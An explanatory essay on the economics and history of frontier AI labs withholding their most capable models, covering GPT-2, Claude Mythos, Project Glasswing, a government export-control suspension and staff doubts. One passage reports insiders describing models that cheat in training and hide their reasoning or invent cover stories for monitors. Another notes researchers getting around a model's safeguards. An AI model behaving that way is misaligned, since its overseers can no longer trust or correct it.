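# Whether frontier AI labs can afford to withhold their most capable models

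## What does it mean to withhold a model, and what does it mean to afford it?

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. It normally puts a finished model on general release, so that any paying customer or member of the public can use it. Sometimes it withholds the model, selling it only to a few vetted organisations or keeping it for its own staff. Mills (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that some people at two of the largest labs think certain models are too dangerous ever to release. Withholding a model costs money, and how much depends on what the lab sells, what it owes and what it keeps from the public.

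### The labs and what they sell

The research organisation Epoch AI covers five US labs in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026): OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. It believes these five have the most compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that train and run models. Labs with less compute can also reach the frontier. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts the leading Chinese labs as frontier developers because their models are globally competitive.

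OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone companies. Both are public benefit corporations, US companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profit. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company when it reorganised in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

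The other three labs belong to larger companies. Google owns Google DeepMind, Meta owns Meta Superintelligence Labs, and SpaceX owns the lab once known as xAI, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted. A rich parent company can cover a lab's losses, but it also has other uses for its money and chips. Epoch AI points out that Google rents much of its compute to outside firms or uses it for other products, so Google DeepMind cannot use all of it.

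Labs earn money in three main ways. Individuals pay a monthly subscription for a chatbot or coding assistant. Software developers and businesses pay by use, and companies also sign enterprise contracts that cover many employees or build a model into the company's own products. Use is measured in tokens, which *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) defines as small pieces of text or other data that a model processes. In September 2026, Anthropic's list price for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. At that price, a customer pays $1.50 for a job in which the model takes in 100,000 tokens of documents and writes 10,000 tokens of analysis.

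Sums like that add up because businesses run huge numbers of such jobs. According to Sacra, an investment-research site, just over 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 brought in 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. Some 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest. Strauss and O'Reilly report that more than 40% of revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so some of Anthropic's main sales channels belong to its rivals or to its rivals' shareholders. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* attributes much of the growth to customers who hand over longer tasks and so use more tokens on each one. It describes this income as repeatable but not necessarily contractual. A business that pays by the token can send its next job to another lab, which is a large part of why withholding a better model is risky.

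### One pool of chips

A lab spends money on a model at two stages. The first is training, when it runs huge quantities of data through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The lab pays for this before the first sale. The second is inference, or serving, when it runs the trained model to produce output, and this adds a cost with every request.

Serving customers and developing new models draw on the same fleet of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and research and development, whereas research had taken the larger share in 2024. In 2024, OpenAI spent more of its research compute on experiments than on the final training runs of the models it sold. A general release therefore leaves fewer chips for building the next model.

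Keeping a costly model off the market often frees chips without saving the lab money. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Strauss and O'Reilly compare it to an airline that leases aircraft and must start paying when the planes arrive, whether or not it fills them. A contract under which the buyer pays whether or not it uses the capacity is called take-or-pay. A lab bound by such contracts can turn idle serving chips over to research, but it still has to pay for them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, come to about $895 billion.

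### Degrees of withholding

Withholding a model means not giving it general release once it is finished, either temporarily or permanently. The mildest form is a delay of some weeks or months while the lab tests the model, builds safeguards or finds enough chips to serve it. The delay postpones the lab's income and may permanently reduce it, because a model sells best before a competitor matches it.

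Under restricted access, only vetted outside organisations may use the model. These might be security firms, government agencies or a handful of large customers. The lab collects some revenue and learns how the model behaves when outsiders use it, but it gives up the mass market.

A lab can also release less than it has. It can sell a weaker model, perhaps one made by distillation, which means training a model, usually a cheaper one, on the outputs of a stronger one. It can also sell the strong model with safeguards, such as filters that block requests about weapons. In either case, customers see an ordinary product launch, and outsiders may not know that a more capable version exists.

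Internal deployment means that only the company that made a model uses it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this a key source of both benefits and risks from advanced AI. It also notes that "deploy" can often mean more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly include a company's own use. Under those definitions, a model that thousands of employees use every day can count as deployed even if it has not been released. The internal-external gap is the distance between a lab's best private model and its best released one, measured in months or in capability.

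The main use for a private model is AI research. Labs increasingly deploy highly capable models internally to automate that work, with limited outside oversight, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. A lab that expects this to work has a reason to keep using chips to run a model that earns nothing from customers.

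At the far end of the scale, a lab decides not to train the model at all. This is not strictly withholding, since no finished model exists, but people who doubt that internal use is safe propose it as the alternative. It is the only option that saves the compute of the training run and keeps the model from the lab's own researchers. A lab can also go halfway by delaying training. Mills reported that Anthropic put off the pretraining (the long first stage of training) of a recent model for security reasons.

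This order reflects how far the model is kept from the public, but the cost to the lab does not always rise in the same order. A guarded version may suit nearly all customers, so the lab would give up very little. A six-month delay could easily cost more, even though it seems milder.

### Why a lab would hold back

The most familiar reason to withhold a model is the risk of misuse. A model that finds flaws in software can help criminals as well as defenders, and a model that knows a lot about biology raises a similar worry. The concern is about who has access to the model, so labs can partly address it by vetting customers or filtering requests.

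If a lab suspects that a model deceives its users or takes harmful actions nobody asked for, choosing the users carefully does not remove the problem, and the lab's own staff are users too. As Anthropic said in a reply that Mills quotes, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Of all the reasons to withhold a model, doubt about its conduct gives the most support to not training it.

Labs also withhold models for reasons that have little to do with safety. A very large model may cost more to serve than customers will pay, or need more chips than the lab can spare, so the lab waits or sells a smaller one. Withholding a model also makes it harder to copy, because rivals can't buy access, collect its outputs and use them to train a competing product.

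The law may also forbid a release or attach conditions that make it unattractive, but regulation can still apply to a model that a lab keeps internal. Charnock and colleagues cite a duty to file periodic private reports under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and they design their proposed disclosures about internal models partly for those reports.

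Several of these reasons usually apply at once, and a lab has some choice about which to announce. A company that is short of chips can describe a delay as caution. A lab that could not have served the model anyway gives up less by withholding it than it appears to.

### Three tests of affording it

When people say that a lab can or cannot "afford" to withhold a model, they are usually talking about whether it can pay its bills, whether it can keep its place in the market, or whether the people who finance and govern it will let it. These are the cash, competition and consent tests, and a lab can pass any one of them while failing another.

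The cash test depends on gross margin and cash runway. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. A lab that takes in $100 and spends $40 answering requests has a gross margin of 60%. Cash runway is how long a company's cash will last at its current rate of loss. It matters most to a lab that spends more than it earns, as OpenAI did in 2025, when it took in $13.07 billion and lost $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*.

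However, a reported loss can mislead here. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of it came from convertible notes and similar contracts, as Strauss and O'Reilly explain. The company owed investors shares, the shares rose in value, and accounting rules count that rise as a loss even though the company pays out no cash. The operating loss was $1.3 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), whose *Anthropic Files Its S-1* analyzes the prospectus closely, put the company's cash at $131 billion before it sold shares to the public. The cash test depends on how much cash a company has and when its bills are due.

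A lab passes the competition test if it keeps its customers and its technical standing after withholding a model. A lab that uses its best model only for research may lose sales this year but have a stronger model next year. Anthropic's prospectus puts great weight on technical standing. On Mowshowitz's reading, recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Customers do not always want the strongest model. Axios reported in June 2026 that some companies were already looking into cheaper ones, and a lab loses no sales by withholding a model from buyers who would not have paid for it.

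Whether a lab has consent to withhold a model depends partly on who holds the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust, with no financial stake in the company, that elects a majority of the board, and a special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and against its public purpose, so the law leaves them some room to turn down revenue. At OpenAI, the foundation appoints every director and can replace them at any time. But investors without votes can still refuse to put in more money, which may be the stronger check on a lab that needs new money every year.

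Suppose a lab called Alder has $60 billion in the bank, earns $3 billion a month and spends $4 billion, which gives it a runway of 60 months. Alder finishes a much stronger model and keeps it in-house. A rival then releases one nearly as good, and within six months Alder loses a quarter of its sales, cutting its revenue to $2.25 billion a month. Spending stays at $4 billion because most of it goes on take-or-pay compute contracts. The monthly shortfall grows from $1 billion to $1.75 billion, so $60 billion would last about 34 months. Alder still passes the cash test, with nearly three years to spare, but it is failing the competition test badly. If its founders hold most of the votes, they can keep withholding the model anyway, at least until the lost sales exhaust the cash.

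If Alder had $6 billion instead of $60 billion, and no rival had anything better to sell, its customers would stay and its revenue would hold at $3 billion, but it would run out of money in six months. It would pass the competition test but fail the cash test unless somebody put in more money, so its investors would effectively decide whether the model stayed private. If Alder were a division of a large and profitable company, the parent could cover a shortfall of $1 billion a month for years, but the parent's chief executive could also order the model's release at any time.

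## What happened when AI companies held models back?

Alder is invented, but real labs have withheld models since at least 2019. In the early cases, the companies lost few sales because they had almost nothing to sell. By 2026, Anthropic was withholding its best model while earning billions of dollars in revenue each quarter, so its case is a much better guide to what a lab can afford.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

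In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. It published a small version and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce disinformation and spam, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI gave a few outside research groups early access to the larger versions to study misuse. It published bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and two outside researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published a replica of the full model.

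OpenAI lost almost no revenue by delaying the full release of GPT-2 in 2019, because it did not start selling access to its models until 2020. The last months of the delay also did little to protect the public, because outside researchers had already built a replica.

Anthropic gave up more when it held back the first version of Claude in 2022. It trained the model that spring but used it only for safety research, because it did not want to speed up competition between labs. Only its own staff, and later a small group of testers, could use the model. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic put Claude on general release in March 2023, roughly a year after training it. Anthropic said the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, so releasing it would no longer advance the field as much.

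ChatGPT brought OpenAI a mass audience and heavy investment, and Anthropic probably gave up much of both by waiting. It is doubtful that its restraint slowed anyone down. Some observers suspect that OpenAI's staff had heard how good Claude was and built ChatGPT partly in response, though nobody has produced firm evidence for this. If they are right, a private model can set off a race almost as well as a public one, as long as rivals hear about it.

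### Claude Mythos Preview

In March 2026, an accidental data leak revealed a new and more powerful Anthropic model, the next major one the company would hold back, as Nolan recounted in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April and said it did not plan to make it generally available.

Anthropic gave misuse as its reason for withholding the model. According to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker with the same model could have found and exploited those flaws before anyone fixed them, so Anthropic gave defenders a head start.

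Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, which began with eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

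The credits probably cost Anthropic much less than $100 million, since a lab that gives away usage pays only for the computing, which normally costs less than the list price. The sales it lost by denying everyone else access are harder to estimate. It continued to sell its Opus models to the public throughout the hold, and its revenue kept growing.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The slow part was now confirming each flaw, reporting it and getting a repair installed, and withholding the model gave people time to do that. Anthropic thought this time was limited because it expected many other AI companies to have models of the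 same class within 6 to 12 months.

### How a guarded version reached the public

Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general release on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. On the same day, it gave its Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards.

The most important safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for signs of a dangerous request. When a classifier flags something, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. The classifiers cover certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, they also cover attempts at distillation, so the classifiers that protect the public also make the model harder for rivals to copy.

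Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers too cautious. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Someone who finds a minor jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, will usually gain access only to the probably harmless requests in the margin. The drawback is that some legitimate programmers and scientists get answers from the weaker model.

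In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also ran a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses. More than 1,000 hours of attempts turned up no universal jailbreak, one that allows a whole range of harmful uses, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5*.

Anthropic seems to have lost little ordinary business because of the safeguards. They activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and customers paid twice the price of Opus 4.8 for the new model.

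The timing still looks odd, because Anthropic released Fable 5 only a week after writing, on 2 June, that it had not yet built the safeguards a general release would need and knew of no other developer that had. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company had become more confident in its guardrails. Nolan also noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for its stock market listing just over a week before the launch.

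The two statements can be reconciled. On 2 June Anthropic was describing safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. Fable 5's safeguards are strong but imprecise, so the company took most of the cybersecurity ability away from ordinary users and still restricts access to it. Anthropic kept the same split in September, when it put Fable 5.1 on general release and offered Mythos 5.1 only through its trusted access programmes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). In October it opened a wider scheme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

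### Was the hold marketing?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, thinks Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos was a publicity campaign. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he pointed out that Anthropic's valuation jumped after it called the model too dangerous to release. Two months later, just as companies were starting to limit their spending on AI, Anthropic apparently no longer considered the model too dangerous, and anyone could buy it. Marcus also noted that several people behind the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, went on to Anthropic. He thinks they have been repeating the same "scare, hype, release" routine for seven years.

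In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison looked for evidence that the danger was real. He traced one of the flaws that Anthropic said the model had found, in the operating system OpenBSD. The project's public records listed a repair dated 25 March, which confirmed that the flaw was real. The surrounding code was 27 years old, and generations of reviewers had missed the flaw.

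Willison also cited an Anthropic test of whether its models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's best public model, succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Two people who maintain widely used software, Greg Kroah-Hartman of Linux and Daniel Stenberg of curl, had said that AI-written security reports had recently gone from mostly worthless to often very good. They were talking about AI tools in general, so their remarks are evidence of a change across the field and only indirect evidence about Mythos.

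The evidence for the model's abilities was incomplete at first. In April, 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and Anthropic had not yet said how many it had validated, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. One sceptic on Reddit, cited in InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*, suspected that the model was too expensive to run for everyone. Two months later, the partners had counted more than 10,000 serious flaws, which makes it hard to believe that Anthropic had made up the model's abilities.

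Marcus is right that the hold was good publicity, and Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. But Marcus' account doesn't fit later events well. Anthropic has kept refusing ordinary customers the full cybersecurity abilities since June, despite complaints about blocked requests. If the danger had been a sales pitch, the company would have had little reason to do this, because it had already gained the publicity by then.

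According to the DeepLearning.AI article, a company has little to lose by withholding a model while that model outperforms its competitors'. The company gets publicity while it prepares the commercial version, and customers have nothing better to switch to. A lab in second place would get less publicity and be more likely to lose customers.

### A hold by government order

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw it. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were now subject to export controls. Anthropic would need a licence to send either model abroad or to give any foreign person access to it inside the United States, and it faced financial and civil penalties for violations, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful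 AI* (2026).

Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, although the order did not forbid sales to Americans, because it took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The older models stayed on sale. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company also had to cut off its own foreign employees. A lab that withholds a model by choice can still use it for research, whereas this order also restricted use inside the company.

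The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Officials feared that hostile users could do the same. Anthropic replied that the method exposed nothing special. All eight other models it tested, including some much weaker and some from other companies, could produce the same demonstration.

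An official told Axios that the administration had already asked Anthropic to pause the release voluntarily and had failed. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei also resisted requests to pull Fable 5 off the market. Anthropic had chosen to hold back a similar model in April, but in June it disagreed with the government about the risk and refused to withdraw Fable 5 until the law required it.

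The suspension lasted 19 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged more harmless programming requests. The company promised government testers earlier access to future models and a significant share of its computing power for their research.

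Nobody has published a figure for the sales Anthropic lost. In its prospectus, the company cites the export controls as an example of government action that could hurt its business, and warns mainly of damage to its reputation and of similar orders in future. Its warning of "material revenue losses" refers to earlier events, when the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Defense Department named the company a supply-chain risk, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

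The best available substitute is a forecast. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares the company's predictions from before and after the order. FutureSearch still expected Anthropic to be earning at a rate of $93 billion a year by May 2027, because it thought most of the business ran on models that the order did not affect. But it cut the chance of a stock market listing before late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, and lowered its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value soon after listing from $750 billion to $627 billion. After the government lifted the order, FutureSearch raised that estimate to about $720 billion.

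These numbers suggest that briefly suspending a lab's best model may not hurt its sales much. However, Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Few customers could have built it into their products, and anyone who had been using Opus 4.8 the week before could go back to it. A lab that withdrew a model after a year of sales would disrupt customers who relied on it, and would probably lose more. A longer suspension would also have given rivals time to catch up. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that foreign customers might gradually switch to suppliers in their own countries, and that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions of dollars.

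### The mathematics models and the size of the gap

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic shared mathematical results from models they had not released. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by one such model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, October 2026). In November, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced using a research version of Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Outsiders could read and check the two companies' results but could not put new questions to the models.

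These may not have been finished models. A research version may need months more work before a lab could sell it, so part of the delay may be ordinary product development. Sources told Mills that the companies have also struggled to make their strongest private models safe enough for the public.

No lab regularly reports the gap between its internal and released models, so outsiders have to infer it from scattered dates. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. That implies a gap of two to five months if he meant the version released in June 2024, or six to nine months if he meant the revised version released that October. The OpenBSD fix that Willison found shows that Anthropic was using its Mythos-class model before 25 March 2026.

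| Model | Earliest date for the private model | General release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | Announced February 2019 | November 2019 | About 9 months |
| First Claude | Trained spring 2022 | March 2023 | About a year |
| GPT-4 | Training ended August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Trained early 2024 | June 2024 | 2 to 5 months |
| Mythos class | In use before 25 March 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | At least 11 weeks |
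| OpenAI's mathematics model | Results posted 6 October 2026 | Still unreleased on 24 November | At least 7 weeks |

The table isn't enough to establish whether labs now keep models private for longer, because its dates mark different events and the last two gaps are minimums. It shows no sign that they did so up to mid-2026, and if anything, the wait had become shorter since 2022. But a three-month delay leaves the public further behind when models improve faster. A lab that uses its private model to speed up research could therefore keep the same delay between building and releasing models and still get further ahead of what the public can use.

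Test scores give another measure of the gap between withheld and public models, though its size depends heavily on the test. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model scored 94.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 94.3% for the best public model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models answered nearly all the questions correctly, so that test could hardly have shown a gap. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% against 66.6% for Opus 4.6 on a test of exploiting flaws in real software, and 80% against 38.7% on a test of searching very long texts. The hold would therefore have mattered little to a customer with short, simple questions but a great deal to a security team outside Glasswing.

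No such scores exist for the models of autumn 2026. Mills' sources described the models only as far more powerful than anything OpenAI or Anthropic had released.

### Doubts among the labs' own staff

For a report published by Axios on 24 November, Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some wanted to deploy future frontier models only internally, and others thought the companies should stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

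The sources were anonymous, and Mills gave no count of how many employees share these doubts. Worried people may also be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. Still, neither company denied in its published reply that the debate was going on. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and stressed that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models.

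The people who spoke to Mills described models that cheat to score well in training and sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. Blocking certain requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, does little about this behavior. The method that ended the Mythos hold after nine weeks may not work for the next hold, so a lab would have to plan for one with no obvious end date.

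Some insiders see a possible compromise in which companies keep their most capable models internal and outsiders get products built on them for particular fields, such as science or mathematics. Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well because people can check a proof without trusting the model that wrote it, while most of what businesses pay for is much harder to check.

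## How much revenue depends on selling the newest model?

Under a compromise like that, a lab would earn most of its revenue from models it had already released. How long it could do so depends on how quickly those models lose value and how easily customers can leave.

### Why a model loses value

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and replaced it with GPT-5.2 four months later, on 11 December. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) point out in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably surpassed GPT-5 within three months. They compare a frontier model to infrastructure that wears out very fast, because its owner has to make money from it before a rival or a successor makes it obsolete.

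Rivals largely decide when a model's selling life ends, so releasing it late usually shortens that life. If OpenAI had delayed GPT-5 by nine weeks, as Anthropic did with its Mythos-class model, it would have lost half of those 127 days. It would have lost less than half the revenue, because many customers would have kept paying for GPT-4o and its other older models.

Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about fiftyfold a year at the median rate, so work that costs $1 today would cost about 14 cents in six months. A leading model's price probably falls more slowly until a competitor matches its performance, but that does not take long. Dubach also cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, in which the performance gap between open-source and proprietary models shrank from 8% to 1.7% in a year.

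Leading labs already face competition from cheaper models. In spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 cost $25 per million output tokens. The Chinese lab DeepSeek charged $3.48 for its V4-Pro model, temporarily discounted to 87 cents, according to readers' comments on *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*. The two models are not equally good, but customers with easy work may not need the better one.

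Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic made the price cuts when it released new versions of its models. A lab that releases no new models avoids losing revenue to such cuts, at least until a rival undercuts it.

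### How easily customers can leave

Businesses that pay by use supplied $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic says in its prospectus that much of its revenue comes without a long-term commitment, and that customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

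At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted sales that it had not yet delivered, equal to less than two months of sales at the following quarter's pace. The timing of this income is also uncertain, because much of it depends on when customers use the service, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). Anthropic now offers cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimum payments and no right to cancel. A lab with many such contracts could withhold a model more safely, although customers that commit for several years may well demand access to new models in return.

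Anthropic's five biggest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and 21% in the third quarter, according to Sacra. The third-quarter share works out to an average of roughly $700 million per customer. Losing one of them could cost Anthropic more than all the price cuts and discounts that Nolan describes.

Switching can be expensive even for customers who are legally free to leave. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues this about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which it credits with 54% of the enterprise coding market. Customers have built the tool into their compliance procedures and the automated systems that test and release their software. PitchBook thinks a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability, has a half-life of 6 to 12 months, while these switching costs last.

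There are few direct measurements of how fast usage moves to a better model, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The market leader can lose its place, as OpenAI did in April 2026 when Anthropic passed it in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Matt Rogers, chief executive of the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential". Withholding an expensive model, however, would do little to increase that risk.

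OpenAI's experience in late 2025 suggests that customers are slow to leave when a competitor releases a better model. Its monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year, even though Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 by then. OpenAI responded with a new model within weeks, so this evidence covers only a short period in second place.

Customers also differ in how quickly they adopt new products. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that individual developers and start-ups adopt a product many months before a large company does. The large company has to get it past its lawyers and its security and compliance staff, then set it up for everyone. A lab that withholds a model for a few weeks therefore loses mostly early adopters' business, since a big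 bank might have spent those weeks reviewing the model anyway.

### Does each model earn back its cost?

A lab can lose money every year even if every model it sells is profitable. Amodei illustrated this to Patel with deliberately simple numbers. A model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, so it makes a $2 billion profit over its life. But in that second year the company also spends $10 billion training the next model, so it reports a $7 billion loss.

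If the model in this example sells evenly over twelve months, it earns $250 million a month after serving costs and pays back its training cost in four months. The lab could withhold it for eight of the twelve months and still break even, but this depends on Amodei's assumption that serving costs only a quarter of revenue.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated GPT-5's profit from press reports and public statements about OpenAI's finances. They could not separate GPT-5's sales from those of OpenAI's other products, so they counted everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its flagship. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of roughly $2 billion, or about 30%. Spending on staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that.

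In the four months before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development. That was more than twice its gross profit during the model's four months as flagship, so by this measure GPT-5 did not recoup its development cost.

The two calculations count different costs. Amodei's $1 billion covers training one model, whereas the $5 billion covers all of OpenAI's research over four months, including failed experiments and work that will help later models. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that research costs can't be cleanly assigned to a single model. OpenAI also spends nearly half of its inference compute on free ChatGPT users, which lowers its margin. A lab that sells mainly to businesses should have a higher margin.

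How long a lab can afford to delay a release depends heavily on the model's margin. If Amodei's hypothetical model had GPT-5's 30% margin, its $4 billion in sales would leave $1.2 billion after serving costs. The model would need ten months to recover its training cost, so the lab would lose money on it if it held the model back for more than two months.

By the time a lab decides whether to release a model, however, it has already spent the training money. Withholding the model then costs it the gross profit on the sales it would have made, which is $3 billion over the year in Amodei's version and $1.2 billion at the lower margin. A thin margin therefore makes withholding a model less expensive, even though it makes training one harder to justify. OpenAI's gross profit from all its products was only about $500 million a month, so delaying GPT-5 by a month would have cost it less than that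 unless it lost customers for good.

FutureSearch forecast that margins would stay above 50% through 2025. It later found that the average margin had stayed above that level, although margins on frontier models had not. Cheaper older models and deals with large businesses had kept the average up. FutureSearch took its frontier figure from Epoch AI, so that figure does not independently confirm the GPT-5 estimate. But the finding about older models helps explain how a lab can keep earning money while it withholds a new one.

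Anthropic's accounts support Amodei's view better than OpenAI's do. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million after paying for research on models it had yet to release. It had developed the models it was then selling when it was a much smaller company and probably spent less on research, so those models probably did earn back their cost. In the third quarter Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, but that included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations.

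Patel objected that a lab that stopped training new models would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. Amodei agreed that a lab that only served its current models would fall behind and lose its customers. But he doubted that margins would vanish, because few companies can afford to compete and their models have different strengths. He compared AI to cloud computing, where three or four large companies all make moderate profits.

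Amodei also explained why no lab spends all its compute on training. A lab with no customers would have no revenue, so it could not raise money or sign contracts for the next year's chips. A lab that withholds one model but sells others avoids this problem.

### Anthropic's two quarters

Anthropic's 2026 results come close to a natural experiment. Revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third, based on figures in Rijo's report. Fable 5 was on sale for only three days of the second quarter because of the government's suspension, but it was on sale throughout the third.

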